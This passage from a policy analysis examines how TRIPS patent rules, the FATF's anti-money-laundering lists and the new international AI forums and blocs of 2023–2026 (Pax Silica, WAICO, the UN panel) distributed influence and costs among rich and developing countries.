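The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects and the Developing Countries 2002* gave much larger figures, estimating that the United States would gain $19 billion a year, Germany almost $7 billion and Japan almost $6 billion, while South Korea would lose $15 billion, China $5 billion and India $0.9 billion. Japan, a net payer in McCalman's results, was a large winner in the Bank's, which shows how sensitive these estimates are to data and assumptions. South Korea's loss would have been nearly 3% of its economy, which is hard to believe. India's figure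 may be too low, because inventors could not patent medicines there, so filings would provide little evidence of what such patents were worth.

The Commission on Intellectual Property Rights' *Integrating Intellectual Property Rights and Development Policy*, a 2002 report for the British government, cited the Bank's figures but cautioned against relying on the exact amounts. The direction of the transfers is much more certain than their size. According to the Bretton Woods Project's *New Bank report sets out trade agenda* (2001), even a Bank report recommended "rebalancing" TRIPS and using compulsory licences more freely.

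*Trade, Innovation and Optimal Patent Protection* (Hémous, Lepot and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer model that includes both invention and trade. It simulates six large developing countries returning to their 1992 levels of patent protection. Welfare, measured as a permanent change in consumption, would rise by 0.48% in China and 0.20% in India and fall by about 0.1% in the United States, Europe and Japan. In this model, TRIPS therefore gave rich countries a small advantage, assuming that it caused the changes in patent protection.

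If tariffs also returned to their 1992 levels, every country would lose, with losses of 1.5% for China and 3.3% for India. Hémous and colleagues conclude that WTO membership as a whole benefited even the countries that TRIPS hurt. This is a good argument for accepting the package once it was offered. But China and India might have cut some of those tariffs anyway, and rich countries could have offered the same trade deal without the patent rules.

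### A forecast for India and what happened

The greatest worry about TRIPS concerned medicines. In *Estimating the Effects of Global Patent Protection in Pharmaceuticals* (2006), Shubham Chaudhuri, Pinelopi Goldberg and Panle Jia studied the Indian market for fluoroquinolones, a class of antibiotics that includes ciprofloxacin. They used sales data from 1999 and 2000 to estimate how buyers switched between products when prices changed, then simulated a market in which patents had forced out all the Indian producers.

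In the simulation without price controls, India lost $305 million a year, equal to about half the country's sales of all systemic antibiotics. Indian companies lost about $50 million of this in profits, and consumers bore the rest. Prices of the remaining foreign products rose by between 100% and 400%. Foreign companies gained only about $20 million, so India could have paid them twice that not to sue and still have been far better off.

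India began granting patents on medicines in 2005. Mark Duggan, Craig Garthwaite and Aparajita Goyal measured the effects in *The Market Impacts of Pharmaceutical Product Patents in Developing Countries* (2016). They compared each drug's price before and after its patent with the prices of drugs that had none yet, which was possible because patent offices decided on different drugs at different times. On average, a patent raised the price by only 3–6%, compared with 100–400% in the simulation. Quantities sold and the number of companies in the market hardly changed.

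The two results are consistent because the simulation assumed that patents would remove competition, which India's government largely prevented. Indian law let companies that had already invested in a drug and sold it before 2005 keep selling it if they paid a reasonable royalty, so patented drugs often still had competitors. Drugs patented abroad before 1995 were exempt. The government could also control prices and threaten compulsory licences.

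Duggan and colleagues found larger than average price increases for recently developed medicines and for those that only one company made when the patent system began. Their study also mainly concerns drugs already on sale in India, so it can't show what Indians would have paid for a later drug if local companies had been free to copy it from the start.

### The case for stronger patents

The standard defence of patents is that nobody would pay for expensive research if competitors could copy the result immediately. Hémous and colleagues' model supports this for the world as a whole. Each country has an incentive to weaken its own patents, because its consumers then pay less while other countries keep rewarding inventors. If every country did this, patents would disappear, world welfare would fall by 1.9%, and all countries would be worse off.

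This justifies cooperation on patents, but not the same rules for every country. The United States, Europe and Japan account for 78% of innovation in the model, and inventors respond mostly to profits in large, innovative markets. World welfare would rise most, by 7.4%, if most rich countries granted very strong patents and China, India and Brazil granted none. Raising all countries with weaker patents to the American level would instead lower welfare by 0.65%. In a 2012 study cited by Hémous and colleagues, Kyle and McGahan similarly found that stronger patents in rich countries led to more drug research, but found no significant effect from patents in developing countries.

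Other models give more favorable results for TRIPS. In *Who enjoys 'TRIPs' abroad?*, McCalman (2005) extended his earlier approach to include the incentive to invent and found that all countries could benefit in the long run, although most would still make net payments abroad.

Patents may also encourage companies to bring technology to countries where they would otherwise fear copying. After sixteen countries strengthened their patent laws between 1982 and 1999, the local subsidiaries of American companies that relied heavily on patents paid over 20% more in royalties for their parents' technology. The subsidiaries also spent more on research, which suggests that the higher royalties partly reflected more technology transfer, not just higher prices for the same technology. These benefits probably matter most in countries that already have engineers and laboratories. South Korea, the biggest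 loser in the World Bank's estimate, accounts for 10% of the world's innovation in Hémous and colleagues' model, while India accounts for less than 1%.

### Compliance and resistance

Most countries changed their laws, though often slowly. Developing countries had until 2000 to apply most of TRIPS, and until 2005 to start granting patents on medicines if they did not already. The poorest countries have since obtained extensions to 2034, or 2033 for medicines. India had to accept patent applications for medicines from 1995 and hold them until 2005. It failed to set up a proper system for this, lost a case that the United States brought at the WTO, and changed its law in 1999.

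The strength of patent protection still varied among countries that formally complied with TRIPS. Hémous and colleagues estimate that inventors could expect about 4.5 years of effective protection in India in 2015, up from 2.3 in 1992 but far below the 12.6 years in the United States. Their estimate accounts for both a patent's legal length and the chance that its holder can enforce it.

India also used the freedom TRIPS left. Section 3(d) of its amended patent law bars patents on new forms of known medicines unless they work better. Patent officials rejected a patent on a new crystalline form of Novartis's cancer drug Glivec under this section, and the Supreme Court upheld the rejection in 2013. In 2012 India granted a compulsory licence for Bayer's cancer drug Nexavar, which cut the price of a month's treatment from about 280,000 rupees to 8,800. TRIPS requires patents on inventions but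 doesn't define how inventive a new drug must be, so a country with skilled lawyers and its own drug industry could comply and still protect its patients.

South Africa had more trouble using that freedom. A 1997 law allowed it to import cheaper versions of patented medicines from abroad. Drug companies sued to block the law, and the United States put South Africa on a trade watch list. HIV treatment could cost over $10,000 a year until the Indian company Cipla offered it for $350 in early 2001. AIDS activists made the lawsuit a worldwide scandal, and the 39 companies still involved dropped it in April 2001. British, German and Swiss companies were among those that sued, although Carl blames the conflict on the greed of drug companies from outside Europe.

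African countries, Brazil and India then took the issue to the WTO. Their position grew stronger in October 2001, when letters containing anthrax killed several Americans and the US government threatened to override Bayer's patent on ciprofloxacin. In November, WTO members adopted the Doha Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health. It states that TRIPS should not prevent members from protecting public health and that each country may decide when to grant compulsory licences.

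The declaration mostly confirmed what the text already allowed, but it made it harder for the United States to punish a country for using those rights. Countries without drug factories still had a problem, because TRIPS required drugs made under a compulsory licence to be mainly for the market of the country that made them. In 2003 members agreed on a waiver for exports to countries without factories, which became a permanent amendment in 2017. The procedure was so cumbersome that for many years only Rwanda used it, to import HIV drugs from Canada.

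Rich countries could also seek stricter rules outside TRIPS. The United States obtained longer or broader protection for medicines in trade agreements with individual countries, where small partners were negotiating without a coalition. A group of mostly rich countries negotiated a separate treaty against counterfeiting, but the European Parliament rejected it in 2012 after mass protests.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, India and South Africa tried to repeat the success of Doha. In October 2020 they asked the WTO to suspend patents, trade secrets and other rights over vaccines, tests and treatments. More than 100 countries supported the idea, and the United States backed it for vaccines in 2021, but the European Union, Britain and Switzerland resisted. The WTO's June 2022 decision covered only vaccine patents. For five years, it let developing countries export more of the vaccines they made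 without the patent owner's consent, but it didn't require companies to share the know-how needed to make them. By then the worst vaccine shortage was over. Members were supposed to decide within six months whether to include tests and treatments, but in 2024 they still had not agreed.

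## The Financial Action Task Force: rules made by a few and applied by almost all

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the world's rules against money laundering. Laundering money means disguising its criminal origin, for example by moving drug profits through several companies until they look like business income. About 40 members write the FATF's rules, and some 200 countries and territories have promised to follow them. The FATF has no treaty and no court, whereas a country that breaks TRIPS can lose a case at the WTO and then face tariffs.

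The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, created FATF in 1989 to keep drug traffickers out of the banking system. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) lists the other founders as the European Commission and eight countries, seven of them European. FATF published 40 recommendations in 1990. The current version includes recommendations that governments outlaw money laundering and the financing of terrorism and make banks check who their customers are.

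FATF has grown from 16 founding members to 40. China joined in 2007, India in 2010 and Indonesia in 2023. Candidates have to be strategically important, which FATF judges partly by the size of their economy and financial sector, so it has mainly admitted the states that the founders most needed to include. Almost all other countries belong to one of nine regional bodies, which can send delegates to FATF's meetings. Some also take part under a "Guest Initiative" (FATF, 2025). But only FATF's members decide, by consensus, the rules and which countries go on its public lists.

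### How a public list makes banking more expensive

FATF's members at first preferred peer pressure to blacklisting, but they published a blacklist in 2000. They suspended it after criticism from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and replaced it in 2007, as Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020) recount in *FATF blacklists don’t work the way you think they do*.

Today, experts from other governments evaluate a country by reading its laws, visiting it and drafting a report, which the members then discuss. A country with bad results usually gets at least a year to fix the problems. If it doesn't fix them, the members can put it on one of two lists. Countries on the grey list have agreed to fix their deficiencies by set deadlines while FATF monitors them. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), the grey list of June 2026, includes 22 jurisdictions. None is a member,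 although Türkiye and South Africa were both on the list in the past while they were members. The blacklist is for countries that don't cooperate, and in late 2025 it consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

Banks impose the costs of grey-listing, although FATF doesn't ask anyone to punish listed countries. A bank in Nepal, for example, can't settle dollar payments itself, so it needs an account with a larger bank that can, known as a correspondent bank. Suppose the correspondent earns $200,000 a year from this account, and after Nepal's listing it has to spend $250,000 a year on extra checks. It will raise its fees or close the account, regardless of what it thinks of Nepal's laws. Large banks also fear fines. HSBC paid $1.9 billion in 2012 to settle American charges that included letting Mexican drug cartels launder money.

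FATF's members had financial power long before it existed, and the United States can cut a foreign bank off from dollars on its own. FATF adds coordination. A country dropped by one correspondent bank could normally turn to another, but when FATF publicly lists a country, banks in New York, London and Frankfurt get the same warning on the same day.

### Effects on laws

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse found that listing countries significantly increased the number of states that made financing terrorism a crime. Banks and investors move money away from listed countries, which makes it costly for those countries to leave their laws unchanged. Morse calls this market enforcement, and expects it to work only if investors see the Task Force as a credible judge and the countries compete for investment.

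As with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, selection makes the effect of listing hard to measure. FATF lists countries because their laws are deficient, so these countries have more left to change than those with good laws, and many get technical help at the same time. But officials' accounts support Morse. One told the political scientist Jason Sharman that the prospect of being blacklisted had concentrated minds like "a gun to the head".

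### How much money listed countries lose

The largest estimate of the financial damage comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, by the IMF researchers Kida and Paetzold (2021). They used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of which FATF had grey-listed. An algorithm selected their control variables from 2,842 candidates, such as American interest rates and each country's credit rating. It picked the variables that best predicted capital inflows, then those that best predicted grey-listing. They then estimated the effect of listing while controlling for both sets.

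The researchers found that grey-listing cut capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.6% to 10.5%. For a country that produces $10 billion a quarter, this would mean $760 million less foreign money each quarter around the listing. The loss is suspiciously large, since only a quarter of the emerging and developing countries in the IMF's data had a bigger quarterly drop in the global financial crisis. The estimate also falls to 4.8% when the window is one quarter either side of the announcement instead of three. And no algorithm can control for a factor missing from the data, such as a corruption scandal that both scares off investors and leads to a listing.

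Lagarda and Verastegui, at the Inter-American Development Bank, found a smaller effect of 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $130–260 million in the same example. When they compared inflows just before and just after FATF published its decisions, they found a drop of 1.2–1.4 percentage points. This second method is more convincing because a country's laws and economy hardly change in so short a time, but it misses any money that investors had already withdrawn during the evaluation. They also cite an analysis of SWIFT, the network that carries banks' payment messages, in which grey-listed countries received 7–10% fewer payments.

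Case-Ruchala and Nance doubt that listing has a general effect. They replicated Morse's estimate that listing reduced banks' cross-border liabilities by about 15%. In the version of their article published in 2024, they show that gaps in the data had left only 10 of the 47 listed countries in her sample. When they included all 47, along with 88 countries that FATF never listed, the reduction was less than 3% and could easily have been due to chance. They had to drop Morse's control variables to include these countries, but dropping them from her original sample hardly changed the result. They also found no drop in foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. Their explanation is that banks consult dozens of competing lists and buy detailed risk profiles of individual clients, so the grey list often adds little to what they already know.

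Grey-listing probably reduces inflows, by closer to 2% of GDP than 8%. But governments act on the loss they expect, so even an exaggerated fear of the list can make them change their laws. Case-Ruchala and Nance suggest this is largely what happens.

### Who follows the rules about anonymous companies

FATF requires governments to make sure authorities can find the real owner of any company. Finding the owner is difficult mainly with shell companies, which have no staff or products. Most serve legal purposes such as holding property, but criminals use them to hide who owns their money. In many countries anyone can buy one online from a company-formation agent for a few hundred dollars.

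Findley, Nielson and Sharman (*Global Shell Games*, 2012) tested whether these agents checked their customers by sending 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries. They posed as 21 consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially, and asked what documents they would need. Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% did not ask for any. One agent offered anonymity for an extra $25 to a customer who fitted the profile of a terrorist financier.

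The team varied the emails at random to learn what made agents more careful. Telling agents about the international rules made no difference overall, even when the email mentioned penalties. Offering to pay extra for secrecy made agents much less likely to ask for certified documents. Agents replied less often to customers from corrupt countries who worked in government procurement, but those who did reply were less likely to ask for certified documents than agents replying to ordinary customers.

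Agents in tax havens and agents in poorer countries followed the rules significantly more often than agents in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017), a later analysis of 1,639 firms in 176 countries, again found the worst compliance in the OECD. Most OECD countries are members of FATF, so firms in the countries that wrote the rule broke it most often.

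Tax havens have good reason to be strict. Allred and colleagues point out that these places have little international power and depend heavily on selling companies, so a blacklisting could ruin them. An agent in Delaware has much less to fear, since FATF has never listed a G7 country. In the experiment, mentioning international law made agents in tax havens more careful but not agents elsewhere, which supports this explanation.

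FATF's grades did not reveal the problem. Allred and colleagues compared them with the firms' behaviour and found that the grade for company ownership explained less than 4% of the differences between firms, and the grades for two related rules explained almost nothing. Countries could get good grades for laws that their agents ignored. Good laws also cost money, and *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) finds that a country's wealth and size are the main factors in how well it complies by official measures. But agents in rich countries did worst in the experiment.

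The researchers found most of their agents through internet searches and wrote only in English, so they probably missed the most secretive firms. They also stopped before buying anything, though in an earlier test Sharman pursued 45 agents to the last step and none changed its requirements. The results are more than a decade old, and FATF has since started to grade how well laws work in practice. In 2021 the United States passed a law requiring companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States.

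### Whether money laundering has fallen

Nobody knows whether the rules have reduced money laundering, because successful laundering goes unrecorded. A rise in banks' reports of suspicious payments could mean more laundering or more careful banks. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009 and that the authorities seized well under 1% of such money. These rough figures suggest that the rules did not have a large deterrent effect at that time.

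Countries also don't always enforce the laws they pass. FATF reported in 2025 that almost 70% of the jurisdictions it had assessed had major or structural deficiencies in prosecuting the financing of terrorism, according to Wealth Professional's *Fragmented rules worldwide heighten the stakes for financial compliance*. FATF had first told countries to make this a crime more than twenty years earlier.

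Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* describes preliminary doctoral research which found that terrorism was still increasing three years after a country was listed. FATF may be more likely to list countries where terrorism is already getting worse, so this finding doesn't show that listing failed, but it also doesn't support the idea that listing makes countries safer.

### What the rules cost outsiders

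A listing can keep hurting a country's economy after it ends. Lagarda and Verastegui found that after FATF removed a country from the grey list, inflows recovered only 40–70% of what they had lost, probably because banks had closed accounts that were expensive to reopen. Financial rules can also hurt exporters who have nothing to do with crime, since an exporter that can't get a bank guarantee may lose the sale. Morse (2020), in *International Institutions and Spillover Effects*, argues that bank rules that large economies imposed after the 2008 financial crisis unintentionally reduced trade finance in weaker economies.

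Charities have suffered too, because FATF tells governments to stop terrorists from abusing them, and governments can use this as an excuse to control critics. In December 2020 Türkiye passed a law that let its interior ministry suspend charity staff under investigation for terrorism, and presented it as a response to FATF. FATF grey-listed Türkiye ten months later anyway and urged it to supervise charities according to their actual risk. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2026) has collected experiences with foreign-agent laws from its partners in Central Europe, the Balkans and Central Asia. Such case studies can't show how often governments misuse FATF's rules, or how many of these governments would have restricted charities without FATF.

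Members can also use the lists against rivals. *The Fight Against Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*, published by GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, argues that member countries are politicising the process. In 2021, for instance, India's foreign minister said that his government had kept Pakistan on the grey list. Pakistan is not a member and had no vote. Russia, which is a member, has fared better. The other members suspended it in 2023 over its invasion of Ukraine but have not blacklisted it, despite repeated Ukrainian requests.

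FATF has responded to some of these complaints. In 2016 it stopped describing charities as particularly vulnerable to terrorists, and in 2023 it told governments to apply only focused and proportionate measures to them. In 2024 it changed its listing criteria to focus on its own members, other rich countries and those with large financial sectors. It now reviews the poorest countries only if they pose a significant risk, and gives them more time. African countries on the grey list fell from 12 in June 2025 to six a year later, though mainly because they completed their reforms. Outsiders therefore had some influence without a vote, but FATF took 15 years to drop its description of charities.

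The members' gains are harder to measure. They got foreign governments to help trace criminals and made foreign banks pay for much of the work. Their own company-formation agents may also have won customers who wanted more secrecy than tax havens offered, although the experiment didn't measure whether any customers moved.

### When the same pressure could work for AI

In the assurance game, a state complies only if it trusts the other side enough. Countries outside FATF did not need this trust, because banks penalise a country for its own deficiencies whatever other countries do. Kenya has a reason to pass the required laws even if it expects Vietnam to ignore them. But this works only because FATF's members control a chokepoint, since most international payments pass through banks in their countries. A closed AI forum could get similar compliance from outsiders if it controlled something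 they needed as much.

They would also have to need it continuously. A bank that loses its correspondent can't make dollar payments the next day, and an AI company can cut off a customer just as quickly. A forum that controlled only the chip supply chain could threaten to withhold new chips from a country but couldn't take away the ones it already had, so it would have very little leverage over a country that runs open-weight models on its existing chips.

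Outsiders must also have no good alternative. The United States, China, Japan and the large European economies all belong to FATF, so a country that loses access to their banks has few other banks to use. If an AI forum left China out, outsiders could use Chinese models. Including China would make the chokepoint much stronger, but the United States and China would then have to agree on whom to exclude.

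Private companies do most of the enforcing for FATF because a small country's banks bring them little profit compared with a possible fine. An AI company might earn billions from a foreign customer, so it would have much more reason to ignore violations. Members of an AI arrangement would therefore need to impose larger fines or check sales themselves.

Even then, countries would probably improve only on what the forum measured. FATF graded countries on their laws for many years, and they responded by passing laws. If an AI forum graded countries on whether they had a safety law, most outsiders could pass one without making any model safer. The forum would have to test what developers actually do, including its own members' developers, as the fake consultants tested company-formation agents.

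## International AI forums and blocs, 2023 to 2026

Governments have set up at least seven international forums on AI since 2023. Most can't impose obligations on anyone, and none can deter banks from doing business with a country, as the Financial Action Task Force can. But the rules of a future AI agreement could easily start in one of them, and the forums differ a lot in whom they admit.

In September 2024 a UN advisory body on AI compared seven initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles, a G7 statement and the declarations of the first two AI summits. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States took part in all seven, while 118 countries took part in none.

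The number of countries outside all international AI initiatives has fallen since 2024, when only 75 of the UN's 193 members belonged to any of the seven initiatives. More than 90 countries signed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026, according to Hickok, Mohan and colleagues' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (2026). Assuming all the signatories are UN members, at least 16 must have come from the 118 that belonged to none of the seven in 2024. Every UN member can also attend the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. No UN member is therefore shut out of every forum now, but the right to attend one shows very little about who has influence.

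### Who gets in and who decides

The G7's Hiroshima process comes closest to a closed forum. In October 2023 the seven governments and the European Union published a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI anywhere in the world. Under the code, developers should, for example, test models before release and publish what the models can and can't do. Japan set up a group of "friends" of the process, which about 50 countries and regions joined, only after the G7 had written the code. Companies can report to the OECD on how they follow it. Twenty organisations did so in the first round in 2025, and no inspector checked their answers.

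A network of national AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test models, started in 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Neither China nor any Latin American country was a member. The members compare methods and run joint tests. In late 2025 they removed "safety" from the network's name.

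The AI summits opened up much faster. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union signed a declaration. About 60 signed in Paris in February 2025, although the United States and Britain refused. Both the United States and China signed the New Delhi text a year later. Hickok and colleagues point out that the summits have no secretariat and no transparent way of choosing the next host.

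General Assembly resolution 79/325 created the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue in August 2025. The Secretary-General proposes the panel's 40 experts, and the Assembly appoints them, with each state having one vote. The Assembly approved the appointments in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel can assess evidence but not prescribe policy, and the Dialogue ends with a non-binding summary by its co-chairs.

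| Forum | Members | Role of companies | Decision rule | Binding force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G7 Hiroshima process | 7 states and the EU | Report on their own conduct | Agreement among the G7 | Voluntary code |
| AI summits | 28 states and the EU in 2023, over 90 states in 2026 | Executives attend and speak | Host leads, each state chooses whether to sign | Voluntary declarations |
| Safety institute network | 9 states and the EU at the start | Make the models that institutes test | Members agree on joint projects | None |
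| Pax Silica (US-led) | 25 signatories by August 2026 | Executives and investors attend summits | Each state chooses whether to sign | Non-binding framework |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (China-led) | 38 signatories | May donate if the council approves | One vote each, consensus or else two-thirds | A treaty creates the body, but it makes no binding AI rules |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | No seats for companies as such | General Assembly appoints the experts | Advice only |
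| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | May take part in discussions | Co-chairs write a summary | None |

### Two blocs and one country in both

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed initially, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had joined by late January, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). The Washington think tank ITIF (2026) counted 25 signatories by August. The AI Opportunity Statement, a separate text from June, has 35 signatories. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the statement as a commitment to favour growth over strict regulation. A country that signs it to get supply deals therefore also takes a position on how to regulate AI.

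China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 founding members. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The total had reached 38 by mid-August. No G7 or EU country has joined. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reports that China was the first to ratify the agreement.

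WAICO's voting rules are much more equal than Intelsat's, which initially gave the United States 61% of the votes. According to Anna Sytnik's summary of the agreement in the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), any state can join, and each member has one vote on the council, which seeks consensus and otherwise decides by a two-thirds majority. With 38 members voting, a decision would need 26 votes, so China would need the support of 25 others, and any 13 members could block it.

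China has more influence over the parts of WAICO's work that aren't decided by vote. The headquarters is in Shanghai, and the agreement neither requires the chair to rotate among regions nor creates a permanent body of independent experts. WAICO can accept money from states, companies and individuals if the council approves, but the agreement doesn't limit any one donor's share or require a public register of donations. In a hypothetical year when membership fees brought in $10 million and China donated another $40 million for training courses, China would still have one vote in 38 but would provide at least 80% of the money. Sytnik belongs to a Russian expert council on BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, and favours Russian participation in WAICO, which makes her criticism more credible.

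Pax Silica has no treaty like this. Its most detailed recent text is the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026, signed by ten countries out of at least 25: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. The declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints in full, defines sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure broadly and makes protecting them a "shared endeavor". The signatories resolve to set up working groups, and the State Department has proposed five. The declaration names no hostile country, sets no deadline and has no penalty for members that do nothing.

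Washington may still enforce membership through a letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement. Outlook Business' *China Or US?* retells a Reuters report on the State Department's draft. In it, the department warns that countries can't combine Pax Silica with membership of rival bodies that expect different things of them, adding that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The draft is undated, and Reuters couldn't establish when the department would send it.

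Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both blocs. Suppose, for illustration, that Pax Silica is worth 6 to Kazakhstan, WAICO is worth 4, and membership of both is worth 10. If the United States forced a choice, Kazakhstan would stay in Pax Silica and lose the 4 from WAICO, although neither bloc had reduced its offer. It would also have a weaker bargaining position in later talks with the United States, because it could no longer easily turn to China. But if WAICO were worth 7, Kazakhstan would leave Pax Silica, and the United States would lose a partner with large mineral reserves.

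WAICO's agreement lets members join other blocs, according to Sytnik, so the Chinese-led body is more open on this point. China puts pressure on other countries in other ways. Outlook Business notes that Beijing has used its dominance in critical minerals as leverage in trade disputes and has considered restricting foreign access to some of its advanced models. Countries that have already downloaded Chinese open-weight models could keep using them but can't count on getting later ones.

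### Whether a seat brings influence

Hosting a summit seems to bring much more influence than signing its declaration. Britain used the first summit to discuss the dangers of frontier AI. Leicht recounts in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that other governments had less interest in this focus as they began to care about AI, until France dropped it. India then turned the discussion to sovereignty, locally useful AI and wider access to AI resources. But a host's influence may last only until the next summit, and Switzerland will choose its own priorities for 2027.

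Hickok and colleagues found that civil society and academic groups had more room to speak in New Delhi than before but still little say in decisions. India had organised expert groups and official preparatory events, and the public could attend the summit. But little of this connected to the decisions on the main agenda, and organisers kept civil society out on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and executives. The declaration doesn't address human rights or include a way to track whether signatories keep their voluntary commitments.

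These researchers want a bigger role for such groups and held their own event at the summit, so they aren't neutral. Their account also shows more about who was kept away from the decisions than about who wrote the text. They describe Modi holding hands with mostly American technology executives as the summit's lasting image, but a photograph can't show that the executives changed the text. A declaration without monitoring also suits governments that don't want to be monitored.

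The wording of the San Francisco Declaration suggests that the other governments were editing an American draft. The declaration uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence", throughout. A footnote explains that for some participants the term refers to "artificial intelligence". The other governments may simply not have thought the word worth disputing.

Small members can sometimes shape technical work more easily than they can shape declarations. In 2025 the safety institutes tested models in ten languages, including Swahili, which Kenya could help assess. The models' safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in other languages than in English. Without Kenya, the other members could still have tested Swahili, but they would have had less reason to think of it.

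Members have also begun to make proposals in WAICO. At its first summit, in Beijing, Iran suggested a department for AI ethics, and an Iranian official said some members liked the idea (Tehran Times, *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*). This is weak evidence that members have influence, since proposals are easy to make. It would be much stronger evidence if the council adopted something China opposed or rejected something China wanted.

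The vote on the UN panel shows that weaker states can outvote the United States when each country has one vote. But the vote only decided who would write scientific assessments, and losing it had little consequence for the United States. If the General Assembly tried to limit how American companies train models, it could not enforce its decision.

A vote is of little use to a government without staff who understand the subject. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, describes delegations that can't follow technical talks and governments that can't afford to send anyone. Paying for two engineers and their flights to Geneva might help such a country achieve more there than a formal seat alone would.

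### What outsiders complain about

Civil society groups from the global South want the UN to restrain AI companies as well as share their technology. Two of their coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, addressed the Global Dialogue in July 2026. APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) says that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy" and that the many summits on AI governance have failed to tackle the main problems. It adds that poorer countries supply cheap labour, minerals, land, energy and water for AI without the power to shape it.

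The coalitions demanded an end to this extraction, action against corporate impunity, fairer rules for data, investment in public computing power, and "common but differentiated responsibilities". That last principle comes from climate agreements, in which all countries have duties but rich ones carry a larger share. In AI it could mean, for instance, that the United States and China pay for safety testing that Malawi can't afford.

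Governments put more emphasis on access. A representative of Uruguay, speaking in July for the Group of 77 and China, a large coalition of developing countries, said that the next divide "will increasingly be about access to the capacity to shape technology" (as quoted by Schoemaker). At the WAICO summit, Iran asked for affordable and non-discriminatory access to computing power and models. UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further at the Shanghai conference where China presented WAICO, saying that a handful of countries or companies can't govern AI. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, uses his words to support WAICO, though they also apply to China and its companies.

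Governments and civil society can make conflicting demands. The civil society coalitions blame Chinese as well as American companies for concentrating power. If WAICO gave a poor country cheap Chinese models, the country's government would have more access to AI, but its citizens would become more dependent on a foreign supplier. Schoemaker calls this kind of arrangement "dependency with better access".

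So far, the UN can offer an alternative only on a small scale. Guterres has proposed a $3 billion Global Fund for AI, which would have paid for less than half of the hardware in a single AI supercomputer, xAI's Colossus.

### Whether anyone has become entrenched

There is little evidence so far that these forums have entrenched any state or firm, partly because they are so new. Pax Silica is a year old, and WAICO is less than five months old. Observers can easily credit the forums with outcomes that would have happened anyway, especially when a government announces a deal and its membership in a forum in the same year.

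Supply deals are the most likely gain from Pax Silica. Its members can access shared investment opportunities, and Kazakhstan's government expects investment, technology transfer and AI infrastructure, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. The June summit in Washington brought officials together with AI companies and investors looking for deals, as Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports. These opportunities and hopes are much weaker evidence of a gain than finished projects would be.

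The UAE is getting an American-backed AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) dates the announcement to President Trump's visit in 2025. The UAE joined Pax Silica only at the beginning of 2026, so the campus can't be a result of membership. Good relations with Washington probably explain both.

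WAICO has the same problem. Sytnik lists what China has promised developing countries: 5,000 places in training programmes, AI centres run with regional organisations, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. These could be very useful, but China could have provided them without founding an organisation. An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW said that China had already been gaining ground in Southeast Asia by helping countries build AI skills.

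Technical standards may matter more in the long run. WAICO's planned functions include harmonising standards, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from the RCC, a regional communications body of post-Soviet states. If 38 countries bought hospital software that met a Chinese-designed standard, American suppliers would have to adapt their products or lose the sales. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* argues that the organisation can shape how the world uses AI without formal authority. This is still a prediction, as is the similar worry that the G7's code will become the template for national laws.

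Some governments already have the advantage of early access to models. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the American safety institute test new models before release, and Britain's institute has had similar access. The companies made these arrangements with individual governments, so a seat in the network didn't give Kenya the same access. The network may make this inequality less harmful by spreading what the better-informed institutes learn about testing.

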